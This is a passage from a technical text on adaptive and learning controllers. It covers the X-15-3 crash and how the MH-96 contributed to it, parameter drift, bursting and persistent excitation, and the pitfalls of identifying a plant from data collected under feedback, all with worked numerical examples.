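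This is nearly the opposite of time-scale separation. The learning loop got its information from the fastest motion in the control loop and kept the control loop's stability margin close to zero.

The scheme relied on the filter's output to measure the oscillation accurately, but Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe how the output could be too high or too low. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements all contain some signal at the filter's frequency, so they could raise the output and drive the gain too low. A large, slow signal could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation. The gain then rose past its critical value, and the oscillation grew until the actuators reached their maximum speed.

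At that point the oscillation continued at a constant size, which engineers call a limit cycle. The X-15's tail surfaces could move at most 26 degrees a second, so a movement of 30 degrees took more than a second. If the controller reversed its command before the movement finished, the surface was still moving in the old direction, and its late response helped drive the next cycle of the oscillation. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so when pitch commands used all their available speed, the pilot had no roll control.

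Slack in the mechanical linkage also made re-entry difficult for this system. The gain should have fallen quickly as the air thickened, but the slack hid small oscillations from the controller and delayed the drop. The gain could stay at its maximum while the safe value fell below it.

The MH-96 flew 65 times with only two persistent faults, and NASA's engineers at the time judged it better than the fixed-gain controllers on the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere. NASA also recorded two flights in which saturation briefly left the aircraft uncontrollable in roll.

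### The last flight

Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight almost second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A B-52 released the X-15-3 at 10:30:07, at 45,000 feet. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip began to arc. The probe had flown before, but never so high. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes.

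Adams reported warning lights for the flight-data computer and instruments. He then switched his main attitude indicator to a mode that pilots used only for precision tasks. Between 10:31:40 and 10:32:00 he rocked the wings for an experiment, banking further than planned, and the nose began to drift slowly to the right. At 10:32:28 he reported losing his pitch and roll dampers. Fifteen seconds later the flight controller told him that he was "looking real good".

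The aircraft reached its peak of 266,000 feet with its nose 15 degrees off course. At 10:33:05 Adams took direct control of the small rockets that turned the aircraft where the air was too thin for its tail to steer it. He should have disengaged the MH-96 at the same time but apparently forgot. His responses also suggest that he was reading the attitude indicator as though it were in its normal mode. The nose kept drifting off course, and at 10:34:01 he said he was in a spin.

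At 10:34:30, after three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and diving at 45 degrees. Seven seconds later the MH-96 went into a limit cycle and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. The X-15-3 began to break up at 10:34:54, at about 65,000 feet. The air there is more than ten times as dense as at 118,000 feet, so the gain needed to fall several-fold in 24 seconds, just when the limit cycle was driving the control surfaces.

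### Two explanations of the accident

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, look for the cause in how the MH-96 interacted with the motion of the aircraft. They had simulated the flight two years earlier in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, representing the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted to about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive, and the gain began to cycle. In this account, the fault moved the aircraft outside the conditions its controller was designed for, and the adaptation was not good enough to bring it back.

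They replaced the MH-96 with another learning controller, a Lyapunov-based design that adds adaptive corrections to a set of precomputed gains. It also calculates how much of the tracking error comes from actuators at the limits of their travel, and excludes that part from the learning. In the simulation, the new controller recovered from the same fault and completed the manoeuvre. They conclude that with such a controller all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely.

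That conclusion goes well beyond what the simulation showed. The simulated fault, a loss of control effectiveness, is the kind of uncertainty that the new controller was designed to handle. An automatic controller also replaced the pilot, so the simulation could not include a pilot misreading his instruments. It did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin. The 80% loss on one side is an assumption. Thompson and Welsh, who had a record of the gains from the flight, report instead that noise repeatedly pushed the gain below its critical value and slowed its return, and that the pitch gain they plotted was representative of the other two axes.

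NASA sponsored a new analysis of the crash while testing an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) concentrates on failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, and on how these affected the pilot's decisions. Jeb Orr, a control engineer at Draper Laboratory, told NASA (2015) that engineers had considered the limit cycle benign when they looked at the flight control system by itself, and that it contributed to an accident because other failures coincided with it. The attitude indicator did not show which mode it was in. Ground controllers could see that the telemetry had become erratic, but they did not warn Adams. Barshi and colleagues think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the malfunctions appeared.

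Even on this reading, the MH-96 contributed to the accident. Barshi and colleagues list its known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain among the contributing factors, and they think the loads from its limit cycle destroyed the aircraft. NASA's engineers gave a slightly different explanation in 1971. They said that saturation removed the damping and control that would have stopped the motions left over from the spin, and that those motions tore the aircraft apart. Orr also used an older method, describing-function analysis, to explain the limit cycle. It replaces a nonlinear part, such as a rate-limited actuator, with a gain and a lag that depend on the size of the oscillation, and then finds the size at which the loop can sustain the oscillation. Orr thinks that designers who relied on simulation alone might have missed this case.

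Dydek and colleagues think the aircraft was lost because its adaptation was crude, and that a controller with a stability proof would have saved it. Orr and colleagues see adaptation as one of several weak components, and think better learning would not have fixed the probe, the display or the silence from the ground.

The timing supports Orr's group on why the aircraft spun. The limit cycle began 36 seconds after Adams reported the spin, so it cannot have caused the spin. The learning loop may still have contributed to the spin by reducing the gain in response to electrical noise, which a fixed-gain controller would not have done. Both groups point to the MH-96 to explain why the aircraft broke up after leaving the spin. The safety record of the other two X-15s can't show how much adaptation mattered, because the X-15-3 had a different cockpit display as well as a different controller.

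Barshi and colleagues think Adams would probably have prevented the limit cycle if he had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. But this safeguard depended on a pilot with an extremely heavy workload remembering to use it.

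## Parameter drift and bursting when the data carry too little information

A learning loop can also fail when it learns very slowly and the plant is running steadily. If the readings barely vary, a small disturbance can influence the learned parameters more than the plant itself does. The parameters then drift, and slower learning only delays the failure. Control often looks excellent until the loop fails, and the standard stability proofs don't cover this case because they assume no disturbance.

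### How a small disturbance defeats a correct proof

Let x be the deviation of a fast plant, such as a small motor, from its setpoint. The plant obeys

dx/dt = a·x + u,

where a is unknown. If the engineers knew a, they would choose u = −(a + 1)·x, which gives dx/dt = −x. Instead they use an estimate θ and let the controller adjust it:

u = −(θ + 1)·x, dθ/dt = γ·x².

Here γ is the adaptation rate. As long as any deviation remains, the gain rises.

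The proof uses Lyapunov's method, as in the previous section, with V = x²/2 + (a − θ)²/(2γ). The first term contributes (a − θ − 1)·x² to the derivative of V and the second contributes −(a − θ)·x², which sum to −x². So V never grows, x and θ stay bounded, and x tends to zero, for any a and any positive γ. The estimate θ need not converge to a. With a = 0 and γ = 10, starting from x = 1 and θ = 0, x tends to zero but θ settles at 2.3.

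Now add a constant disturbance d, such as a slight load on the motor. Writing k for θ + 1 − a, the loop becomes dx/dt = −k·x + d. The deviation settles near d/k, which is small but never zero, so k keeps rising at the rate γ·d²/k². Integrating gives

k³ = k(0)³ + 3γ·d²·t,

and k grows roughly as the cube root of 3γ·d²·t, without limit. The derivative of V is now −x² + d·x, which is positive whenever x lies between 0 and d. Once k exceeds 1, x is always in that range.

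Annaswamy and Fradkov describe this as wind-up, because the adaptive law is an integrator whose value a disturbance can increase indefinitely. The running sum in a PID controller is also an integrator, but it adds up a deviation that can change sign, whereas the adaptive law adds up x², which is never negative.

With a = 0, γ = 10, d = 0.1 and k starting at 1, the gain reaches 2.7 after a minute, 5.7 after ten minutes and 10.3 after an hour. This does no harm in the plant as modelled, since a higher gain only makes the deviation smaller. But if each command reaches the motor 0.1 seconds late, a delay the designer left out, the loop is stable only while k times the delay is below π/2. The limit on k is therefore 15.7, which it reaches after about 3.6 hours.

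Throughout that time, an operator would have seen the motor improve, with the deviation falling from 0.1 to 0.0064. Time-scale separation would not have helped, because k was rising by only 0.0004 per second when the loop became unstable. After that, the oscillation and x² grew together, and because θ can only increase, the loop never recovered. With half the disturbance, the loop would have taken four times as long to become unstable, or about 14 hours.

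### From drift to bursting

Many adaptive laws can move a parameter in both directions, in which case the failure may be temporary. Brian Anderson's explanation of bursting uses the first-order plant dy/dt = −c·y + b·u, where b and c are unknown. The controller estimates them as b̂ and ĉ and sets its feedback gain to (m − ĉ)/b̂ to place the closed-loop pole at −m, where m is the bandwidth the designer wants.

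At a constant setpoint everything settles, and the plant's equation reduces to c·y = b·u. The records then reveal the ratio b/c and nothing else. Any pair of estimates with the right ratio fits them perfectly, and noise can move the estimates along this line of pairs without any reading to oppose it. Substituting such a pair into the loop puts the actual pole at

−b·m/b̂.

Suppose b = c = 1 and m = 2. With b̂ = 1 the pole is at −2, as intended. With b̂ = 4 it is at −0.5, and the loop is four times too slow. As b̂ falls towards zero the feedback gain becomes very large, and when b̂ turns negative the pole becomes positive and the loop unstable. With an unmodelled delay of 0.1 seconds, the loop would already become unstable when b̂ fell to 0.12. If the controller also scales the setpoint by its estimates, y stays exactly at the setpoint for every stable pair of estimates, so the approaching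 instability can't be seen in the output.

Once the loop is unstable, y and u swing widely, which gives the estimator the variation it lacked. It can now separate b from c, so the estimates return to roughly their true values and the loop settles until noise moves the estimates away again.

Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* shows bursts that occur without noise. The plant is y(t+1) = θ₀·y(t) + a + u(t), and the controller's model omits the constant a. The controller has a setpoint y₀ and estimates one parameter, θ̂. At equilibrium the output equals y₀, but the estimate is wrong by a/y₀ because the model can account for a only through the term proportional to y. Small deviations from equilibrium are then multiplied by −a/y₀ at each step.

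With Åström's values of θ₀ = 1.5, y₀ = 1 and an adaptation gain of 0.1, the equilibrium is stable at a = 0.9, and the estimate settles at 2.4. Linearising the equations shows that the equilibrium becomes unstable when a reaches about 0.95. Beyond that, the output alternates around its setpoint in growing swings, which pull the estimate back down towards 1.5. The constant push then slowly raises the estimate again.

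Sensor noise can do something similar, since the adaptive law feeds it into the parameters, which multiply the signals. Åström reduces this to a stable first-order system whose coefficient fluctuates at random. The average deviation still decays as usual, but the distribution has fat tails. When the coefficient's noise intensity is 1 in his units, a large excursion is only about eight times as common as one twice its size. At intensities above 2, the variance is infinite. An engineer who tests such a loop for a week and records the largest excursion may learn little about the largest one in a year.

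### Persistent excitation

The missing ingredient in all of these examples is persistent excitation. Collect the signals that multiply the unknown parameters into a vector φ(t); for Anderson's plant it contains y and u. The signals are persistently exciting if there are a window length T and a positive number α such that, for every starting time t,

∫ φ(τ)·φ(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ α·I,

where the integral runs from t to t + T and I is the identity matrix. In words, every window of length T must contain enough variation to test every combination of the parameters. At a constant setpoint with y = u = 1, raising one parameter and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing, so the integral is zero in that direction however long the window. If y and u were sin t and cos t, the integral over one full cycle would be π in every direction.

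According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, the condition is necessary and sufficient for the parameters to converge to their true values. Good tracking does not require it, so operators can't tell from the tracking error whether the condition holds.

Disturbances make the requirement stricter, because the variation must also be large compared with them. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, gives a short proof of this for a wide class of estimators. Suppose the true parameter is 1, the signal multiplying it has size 0.01, and disturbances can reach 0.1. A disturbance of 0.04 then produces the same measurements as a parameter of 5 with no disturbance. Any estimator that finds the true parameter from data without disturbances will therefore converge to 5. If the signal then jumps to 1, the prediction is wrong by 4.

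Even if disturbances never exceed 0.001, a correspondingly weaker signal still leads to the same error of 4. The size of the burst depends on how wrong the parameter can get and how large the later signal is, and hardly at all on the disturbance. Tsakalis concludes that bursting comes from the quantity the estimator minimises rather than from the particular algorithm, so a better method of finding the best fit would not remove it.

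### Rohrs's counterexample

By the end of the 1970s several groups had proved adaptive controllers stable, but their proofs assumed that the designer knew the order of the plant. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982) challenged that assumption and concluded that "none of the adaptive algorithms considered can be used with confidence" in practice. Two other researchers then found errors in the simulations. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) published corrected simulations in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* and reached much the same conclusion.

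The controller's model of the plant is 2/(s + 1). The real plant is

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229),

in which the second factor is a fast, well-damped response that the model leaves out. The reference model is 3/(s + 3). The controller adjusts two gains, one on the command and one on the measured output. According to the first-order model, a feedback gain of 1 is ideal and every higher gain is also stable. For the real plant, the Routh–Hurwitz test gives a limit of about 17, where the loop oscillates at 16.1 radians per second. The simulations began at 0.65, well inside the stable range.

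| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | The oscillation and the gains grow steadily, then instability |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | None | No instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | The output seems to settle, but the feedback gain drifts until the loop is unstable |
| 0 | 3 | The output settles for a long time, then the same drift and instability |

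The last case works like the motor example. With a command of zero, the adaptive law multiplies the measured output by itself, and the square is never negative. In the fourth case, the law multiplies two sine waves of the same frequency, and their product generally has a non-zero average. The integral of that average grows for as long as the disturbance lasts, even though both signals stay bounded. Rohrs and colleagues call this an infinite gain, and none of the algorithms they tested could stop the drift at any disturbance frequency they tried. They also found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output, as in the formula for k³ above.

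The counterexample's implications for adaptive control in general are less clear. The corrected disturbances are large, between 0.1 and 3, with commands of 2 or 0. Rohrs and colleagues argue that the loop would fail "no matter how small the disturbance", but by their own scaling law, a disturbance a hundred times smaller would take ten thousand times as long to make it fail, and some plants would be shut down for maintenance before then.

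A more serious objection is that the tests fail because a constant command carries too little information, not because the adaptive law is flawed. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe later proofs that the same laws, unmodified, keep all signals bounded if the excitation exceeds a fixed multiple of the largest disturbance. But excitation alone isn't enough when the model is wrong. The command in the first test varies enough to determine both gains, and the loop still fails because at 16.1 radians per second the real plant lags far behind the model. Rohrs and colleagues accept that a designer can prevent this failure by restricting the commands, but add that nobody can restrict the disturbances.

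The evidence supports Rohrs and colleagues' view of the algorithms of their time. Plants spend long periods at a constant setpoint, which is chosen by the operator, not the designer. Rohrs and colleagues said their broader verdict would stand unless someone removed the harmful reaction to disturbances, and much of the later research tried to do that.

### The repairs and what each one costs

The motor example is simple enough to show the price of each repair. Left alone, it fails after 3.6 hours, when k reaches 15.7.

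A dead zone stops the learning while the deviation is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, k stops at 2, where the deviation d/k is 0.05. The deviation then stays at that value, about eight times what the drifting controller had achieved just before it failed. The designer must also know how large the disturbance can get. If the load on the motor rises tenfold, to 1, the loop becomes unstable in about two minutes, before the deviation falls below the threshold. Tsakalis simulated a dead zone on another plant and found that it greatly reduced the bursts but increased the average error. He also proved that a dead zone gives no useful guarantee against bursts if the plant itself slowly changes, which is usually the reason for making the controller adaptive.

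Leakage, or σ-modification, continually pulls the parameter back towards a preset value, usually zero. The law becomes dθ/dt = γ·x² − σ·θ. With σ = 0.01, k settles at about 2.5 and the motor is safe. But leakage also erases correct learning. Suppose a = 3, so that the plant is unstable by itself and θ must stay above 2. If there is no disturbance, θ has reached 3 and the deviation is almost zero, leakage brings θ below 2 in about 40 seconds. The deviation then grows until it drives θ up again. Leakage has therefore caused bursts. They gradually shrink, but a permanent deviation of about 0.045 remains.

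Projection confines each parameter to a fixed range. If θ cannot exceed 9, k climbs to 10 in 55 minutes and stays there, below the stability limit of 15.7. The preset limits on a petrol engine's fuel corrections serve the same purpose. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, many of the proofs that cover unmodelled dynamics rely on projection. Projection requires a range that includes the right value and excludes every dangerous one, and the designer may not know such a range. If the motor's delay were 0.2 seconds instead of 0.1, the stability limit would be 7.9, and the same projection would let k rise past it and the loop fail.

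Tsakalis shows in a simulation that the loop can burst when the permitted range is too wide. The correct feedback parameter is −1, and the permitted range is −4 to 4. A disturbance of at most 0.5 acts against the output, so a parameter of 4 looks perfect while the disturbance lasts, and the estimate moves to nearly 4. When the disturbance then stops and the command rises, the loop bursts. This cycle repeats for the whole run.

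He then shrinks the range as data arrive by keeping only the parameter values consistent with every measurement so far. This suppresses most of the bursts without increasing the average error, but it needs more computation and a reliable bound on the disturbance at every moment. If a disturbance exceeds the bound, there may be no consistent values left, and the algorithm has to start again. For plants that change over time, Tsakalis expects the bursts to return.

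Normalisation divides the update by a measure of signal size, for instance 1 + x². This helps when signals are large, but it does almost nothing to prevent drift, because drift happens when signals are small. In the motor example, it postpones the failure by about a second and a half. Åström's example and Tsakalis's simulation both used normalised estimators, and both systems still burst. Normalisation also slows learning after a sudden fault. At a deviation of 10, learning is about a hundred times slower than it would be without normalisation.

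Adding excitation addresses the cause. Suppose the command to the motor is a sine wave of size R at one radian per second, and the controller compares x with a reference model that receives the same command. (With no command, this is the original law.) If the learning is slow enough for averaging, and ignoring the delay, R = 1 holds k at about 1.07, close to the ideal value of 1. With R = 0.1, k settles at 5.2, and with R = 0.03 it would go to about 45, far past the limit. So the wave must be large compared with the disturbance. But a wave of size 1 moves the motor by 0.7 in each direction, seven times the deviation the disturbance would cause at the ideal gain. Few plant owners would accept that permanently, although they might accept it for an hour each month.

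The last option is to switch the adaptation off when the data are poor, for example when the excitation integral over the last window falls below a threshold. The motor then keeps k at 1 and its deviation at 0.1 indefinitely. However, the controller can't adapt to real changes in the plant until the data improve. Tsakalis proves that some of this loss is unavoidable. During a quiet period the plant's parameters can change without affecting any measurement, however slowly they move, and the whole error then appears at once at the next large command. Freezing the controller's parameters at least prevents it from adding its own error.

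For most plants, the sensible combination is probably projection with a tight range, a switch that stops learning when data are poor, and occasional planned tests that supply good data. This loses much of the appeal of continuous self-optimisation, because the controller then learns mainly during the planned tests.

### Neural networks that keep training

A neural-network controller has the same problem if only its outer layer changes in service. The inner layers compute a fixed set of features from the measurements, and the outer layer adds them up with adjustable weights. These weights correspond to θ, so the same kind of proof applies, with the same weakness. The Neural-Fly drone adapts in roughly this way, although it adjusts only a few coefficients.

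The difference is in the number of parameters. Determining a thousand outer weights requires signals that vary in a thousand independent directions, but a plant at a steady setpoint provides only a handful. The problem can arise with just two weights. Suppose the network's output is w₁ + w₂·z, where z is a measurement that has stayed at 1 for weeks, and a constant disturbance requires an extra output of 0.1. Starting from zero, gradient descent adds 0.05 to each weight. The output is now correct at z = 1, but w₂ is a gain, so the controller responds differently to every change in z. At z = 5, it adds 0.3 instead of the correct 0.1.

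There is less theory for networks whose inner layers also keep training. Annaswamy and Fradkov found few such results in 2021, because convergence is very hard to prove once the adjustable weights no longer enter linearly. They consider a network trained thoroughly on one plant, after which the plant changes in an unforeseen way and the disturbances change too. They call such a loop "highly prone" to bursting and its analysis an open problem. They based this judgement on theory, without experimental evidence of how often bursting happens.

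Machine learning already uses some of these repairs under other names. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, is a form of leakage. In a controller that trains through long quiet periods, it could erase useful learning in the same way. Mixing in stored data from more varied periods could supply the missing excitation, but those data become misleading once the plant has changed.

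Most of the industrial systems described earlier use frozen networks, which cannot drift. For controllers with a memory, the risk depends on how long they keep information. The walking robot in RMA summarises only its recent movements, so an error in the summary can't build up for hours as θ did. A language-model supervisor could drift much as the motor's controller does if it reacts to every small remaining deviation by adding a note to respond more strongly, and never deletes these notes.

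## Why data collected under feedback can confirm a wrong model

Plentiful, varied data can also mislead a learning controller. The readings in the examples below vary much more than those in the examples of drift, which hardly varied. But the controller's own rule determined every command, so the records may show nothing about how the plant would behave under a different rule. A model fitted to such records can predict every reading correctly and still be badly wrong, and nobody notices the error until the controller or an engineer uses the model to choose a new rule.

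### One gain fits many models

Suppose the chilled-water plant obeys

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t),

where w is a small random disturbance and the true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1. Without control, a deviation would grow by 20% at each step. The controller has always used a gain of k = 0.7, so u(t) = −0.7·x(t) and the records follow

x(t+1) = (a − 0.7·b)·x(t) + w(t) = 0.5·x(t) + w(t).

Engineers could record this loop for years and learn only that a − 0.7·b equals 0.5. Persistent excitation fails in one direction because u is always the same multiple of x. Loops with many variables have the same limit. According to *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018), engineers can estimate only the closed-loop matrix under a fixed linear feedback.

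A rival model with a = 0.71 and b = 0.3 also gives 0.71 − 0.21 = 0.5, so it predicts the records exactly as well as the true model. Testing it on records the engineers had set aside would not reveal the error, because those also come from a gain of 0.7.

The rival model fits the recorded data perfectly but describes a different plant. In that model, deviations die out without any control, and commands have less than a third of their true strength. The ideal gain in that model is 0.71/0.3, or about 2.37, which should remove any deviation in one step. On the true plant, this gain multiplies each deviation by 1.2 − 2.37 = −1.17. If the water starts 4 degrees too warm, its successive deviations are 4, −4.7, 5.4, −6.4 and 7.4 degrees, a growing oscillation.

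Every pair with a = 0.5 + 0.7·b fits the records equally well, but only some of these pairs lead to an unstable loop. If the controller adopts the gain that is ideal for an estimate b̂, the true plant multiplies deviations by 0.5·(1 − 1/b̂). For positive estimates, the loop becomes unstable only when b̂ is below 1/3, because underestimating the strength of commands makes the controller overcorrect. Overestimating it makes the corrections too weak but leaves the loop stable.

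The oscillation provides the missing information because the records now contain a second gain, and two equations are enough to find both a and b. A controller that updates at every step could then correct itself almost immediately, but a versioned controller would keep the bad gain until the next release unless someone switched it off.

### How much the commands must vary

Subtracting the true model's prediction from the rival's gives

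−0.49·x − 0.7·u = −0.7·(u + 0.7·x).

The term in brackets is the difference between the actual command and the one the old controller would have given. The rival model's error is proportional to this difference, so it is zero when the two commands match.

Engineers can distinguish the rival model from the correct one by adding a small random probe e to each command. The loop becomes x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + b·e(t) + w(t), so b can be estimated from how x responds to the probe. The standard error of the estimate is roughly the size of w divided by the product of the size of e and the square root of the number of readings. If w has size 0.1, probes of the same size determine b to within about 0.1 after 100 readings. Probes a tenth as large need 10,000 readings for the same precision. At one reading a minute, that takes about a week instead of less than two hours.

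Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, prove a similar result for world models, which are neural networks that predict what will happen next from camera images or other measurements and a proposed action. In their setting, each action in the training data is a mixture of habit and chance,

action = √(1 − σ²)·K·z + σ·η,

where z is the state of the plant, K is the fixed feedback rule and η is random noise. The average size of the actions stays the same, and σ sets how much of each action the state does not determine. If σ is above zero and the network can recover the state from its measurements, a model that fits the data perfectly also predicts untried actions correctly.

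In practice, training does not fit the data perfectly. For any small excess error δ on the training data, Zhang and colleagues construct a model whose error on freely chosen actions is δ/σ², which is 25δ at σ = 0.2 and 400δ at σ = 0.05. At σ = 0, a model can have no excess error on the training data and still be wrong about every other action. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training will usually find them.

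Zhang and colleagues then trained networks on a simulated plant with two state variables and two actions, which the networks observed through four nonlinear distortions. They used 100,000 transitions at each of six values of σ from 0 to 1, with five runs for each distortion. At σ = 0 the networks predicted habitual actions accurately but other actions poorly, and they could not separate the effect of the state from the effect of the action. Both problems shrank as σ rose.

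Each trained network was also used to choose among 210 six-step action sequences for reaching a goal. The plant often finished far from where the network had predicted when the training data had little variation, but this error nearly vanished with ample variation. Because the plant was linear with Gaussian noise, as the theory assumes, the experiment supports the explanation but doesn't show how severe the problem is in records from real robots or factories.

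### When commands respond to disturbances

Feedback can also produce a single, confident estimate that is wrong. In the probing example, each disturbance arrived after the controller had chosen its command, so the command and the disturbance were unrelated. But many disturbances last longer, such as hot weather, which raises the heat load for days while the controller keeps responding to it.

Suppose an engineer uses daily averages and the plant settles well within a day. The average deviation X depends on the average command U and the heat load D:

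X = b·U + D, with U = −0.7·X.

Here b is the full effect of a command once the plant has settled, and its true value is again 1. On hot days the water is warmer and the controller commands more cooling. A least-squares fit of X against U therefore gives a slope of −1/0.7, or −1.43, which implies that cooling warms the water. This slope describes the inverse of the controller instead of the plant, and more data of the same kind would make the engineer more confident in the wrong slope.

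Adding a random adjustment R to each day's command reduces the bias. The fitted slope is 0.20 if R varies as much as the heat load, and 0.87 if it varies three times as much. A better method is to estimate how X and U each change with R, which is independent of the weather. Raising R by one unit changes both X and U by 0.59, so their ratio is 1, the correct value. Statisticians call this the method of instrumental variables.

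*Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2026) describes two older approaches. Direct methods fit the plant and the noise together without using knowledge of the controller. For linear plants, they converge to the true model if the noise model is accurate, but real disturbances often prevent that. Indirect methods estimate how the whole loop responds to an added signal, then use the known controller to work out the plant. In the example, this means solving b/(1 + 0.7·b) = 0.59 for b. For linear plants, this works even with a wrong noise model, but the engineer must know exactly what the controller did, so a sticking valve could invalidate the calculation.

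Meroi and colleagues extend the indirect approach to neural networks. They consider only models that are stable under the controller that collected the data, because the real loop was stable under it. In their experiments, the method could identify unstable plants on which unrestricted models diverged. But the restriction does not remove the ambiguity about other controllers. The rival water model is stable at a gain of 0.7, so the restriction would not exclude it.

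### Changing the controller in small steps

Brian Anderson gives an example of a model that suits one controller and not another. He compares the plants 1/(s + 1) and 1/[(s + 1)(0.1s + 1)], the second of which has an extra lag of 0.1 seconds. With a feedback gain of 1, both outputs rise smoothly to 0.5 after a unit step in the setpoint and differ by at most 0.063. An engineer with noisy records could reasonably leave the lag out of the model. With a gain of 100, the simpler model predicts that the output settles in about 0.04 seconds without overshoot, but the plant with the lag overshoots by 58% and oscillates five times a second.

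A model that is poor without feedback can also be accurate with it. Under a constant input, the output of 1/s grows without limit, while the output of 1/(s + 1) settles, so the first is a poor model of the second. Under proportional feedback with a gain of 100, however, the two loops have poles at −100 and −101 and behave almost identically. Whether a model is good therefore depends on the controller used with it, and the engineer needs a model that is good for the controller that has yet to be built.

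Iterative redesign addresses this problem in rounds. Engineers record the plant under the current controller, fit a model, install a slightly more aggressive controller and record again. In the water plant, they might raise the gain from 0.7 to 1.0 instead of 2.37. The rival model predicts that deviations will then shrink to 0.41 of their size at each step, but they shrink to 0.2. The engineers now have two equations, a − 0.7·b = 0.5 and a − b = 0.2, which give a = 1.2 and b = 1, so they can set the next gain to the correct value of 1.2. Jumping to 2.37 would have provided the same information but caused a growing oscillation.

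To decide whether a change is small enough, engineers can use the ν-gap, a distance between 0 and 1 introduced by the control theorist Glenn Vinnicombe. For two constant gains it is

|k₁ − k₂| / (√(1 + k₁²)·√(1 + k₂²)).

For systems whose response depends on frequency, engineers take the largest corresponding value over all frequencies and check an additional stability condition. Every stable loop has a stability margin on the same scale. If the ν-gap between the old and new controllers is smaller than the current loop's margin, the new loop will be stable.

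At a gain of 0.7, the water loop has a margin of 0.40. Raising the gain to 1.0 gives a ν-gap of 0.17, which is within the margin, so the change is safe. Raising it from 0.7 to 2.37 gives a ν-gap of 0.53, which exceeds the margin. The test would allow any gain between 0.2 and 1.64, which is somewhat conservative because the loop is stable up to 2.2. The ν-gap also explains Anderson's example, where the two plants are about 0.085 apart. With the simpler plant, the loop tolerates a ν-gap of 0.7 at a gain of 1, but only 0.01 at a gain of 100.

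This protection works only if the engineers measure the margin on the real loop by injecting test signals and recording the response, which again means disturbing the plant. If they calculate the margin from the rival model instead, they get 0.71, and the disastrous jump appears safe.

Small gain steps also provide less information. The estimate of b is the change in the loop's decay factor divided by the change in gain. Suppose each measured factor could be wrong by 0.03. The error in b could then reach 0.2 after a step of 0.3, but 2 after a step of 0.03, which makes the estimate useless.

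### Probing against caution

Every command in Feldbaum's dual control involves this conflict. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the counterpart of probing as caution, which protects the plant while the model is uncertain.

In the water plant, a cautious controller uses a smaller gain when b is more uncertain. Suppose a is known to be 1.2, and the estimate of b has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of s. The gain that minimises the expected squared deviation at the next step is 1.2/(1 + s²), which is 1.2 when s = 0 and 0.6 when s = 1. A certainty-equivalent controller uses 1.2 in both cases because its gain doesn't depend on s.

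When a cautious controller is uncertain about b, it uses smaller commands, which produce less information about b and can therefore sustain the uncertainty. If b also changes over time, the uncertainty s grows and the controller reduces its commands further. On a plant that settles without control, the controller could end up barely acting.

Probing can worsen control in the short run. When the water is exactly at its setpoint, the best command for the next step is zero, which gives no information about b. If s is 0.5 and the noise has size 0.1, a deliberate command of 0.2 would halve the variance of the estimate but cause an expected squared deviation of 0.05. Whether that is worthwhile depends on every later decision the better estimate would improve. An optimal dual controller has to account for all of these decisions under every set of estimates it might later have, which is unmanageable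 except in very small problems.

### Convergence to a false model

A controller that never probes can settle permanently on a false model. According to *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026), Petr Mandl proved in 1974 that certainty equivalence eventually finds the true model if any two candidate models make different predictions for every state and every action. Few problems meet this condition. Even choosing between slot machines fails it, because playing one machine teaches the gambler nothing about another.

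*Adaptive control of Markov chains, I* (Borkar and Varaiya, 1979) analyses a learning controller without Mandl's condition. A Markov chain moves at random between states, here with probabilities that depend on the controller's action and an unknown parameter. The controller has a finite list of possible parameter values and a fixed control rule for each. At every step it picks the value that makes the data so far most likely and applies the corresponding rule. The paper proves that the estimate converges to a value that gives the true transition probabilities under the rule the controller ends up using. That value may still give wrong probabilities for actions the rule never takes.

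A similar trap exists in the water plant if commands cost energy, so that the controller minimises the average of x² + u². Suppose it considers only two models:

| Model | a | b | Best gain | Lowest predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.2 | 1 | 0.79 | 1.95 |
| False | 0.917 | 0.058 | 0.30 | 5.74 |

The costs are in units of the variance of w. At a gain of 0.3, both models predict that each deviation shrinks to 0.9 of its size. If a few unlucky early readings favour the false model, the controller switches to a gain of 0.3, and no later reading can favour either model. The cost settles at 5.74, as the false model predicts, so the controller appears to be doing as well as possible even though its cost is almost three times what is necessary. Retraining loops can reach a similar state, called performative stability, which the next section discusses.

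The theorem does not establish how often this happens. With a continuous range of candidates, the gain keeps changing as the estimates move, which provides some information. The trap also disappears in this simple plant if there is no penalty on commands. The controller then chooses the gain that its model predicts will bring the water to its setpoint in one step, and the data can match that prediction only if the gain is a/b, the correct one. This helps explain why self-tuning regulators can work well with a bad model.

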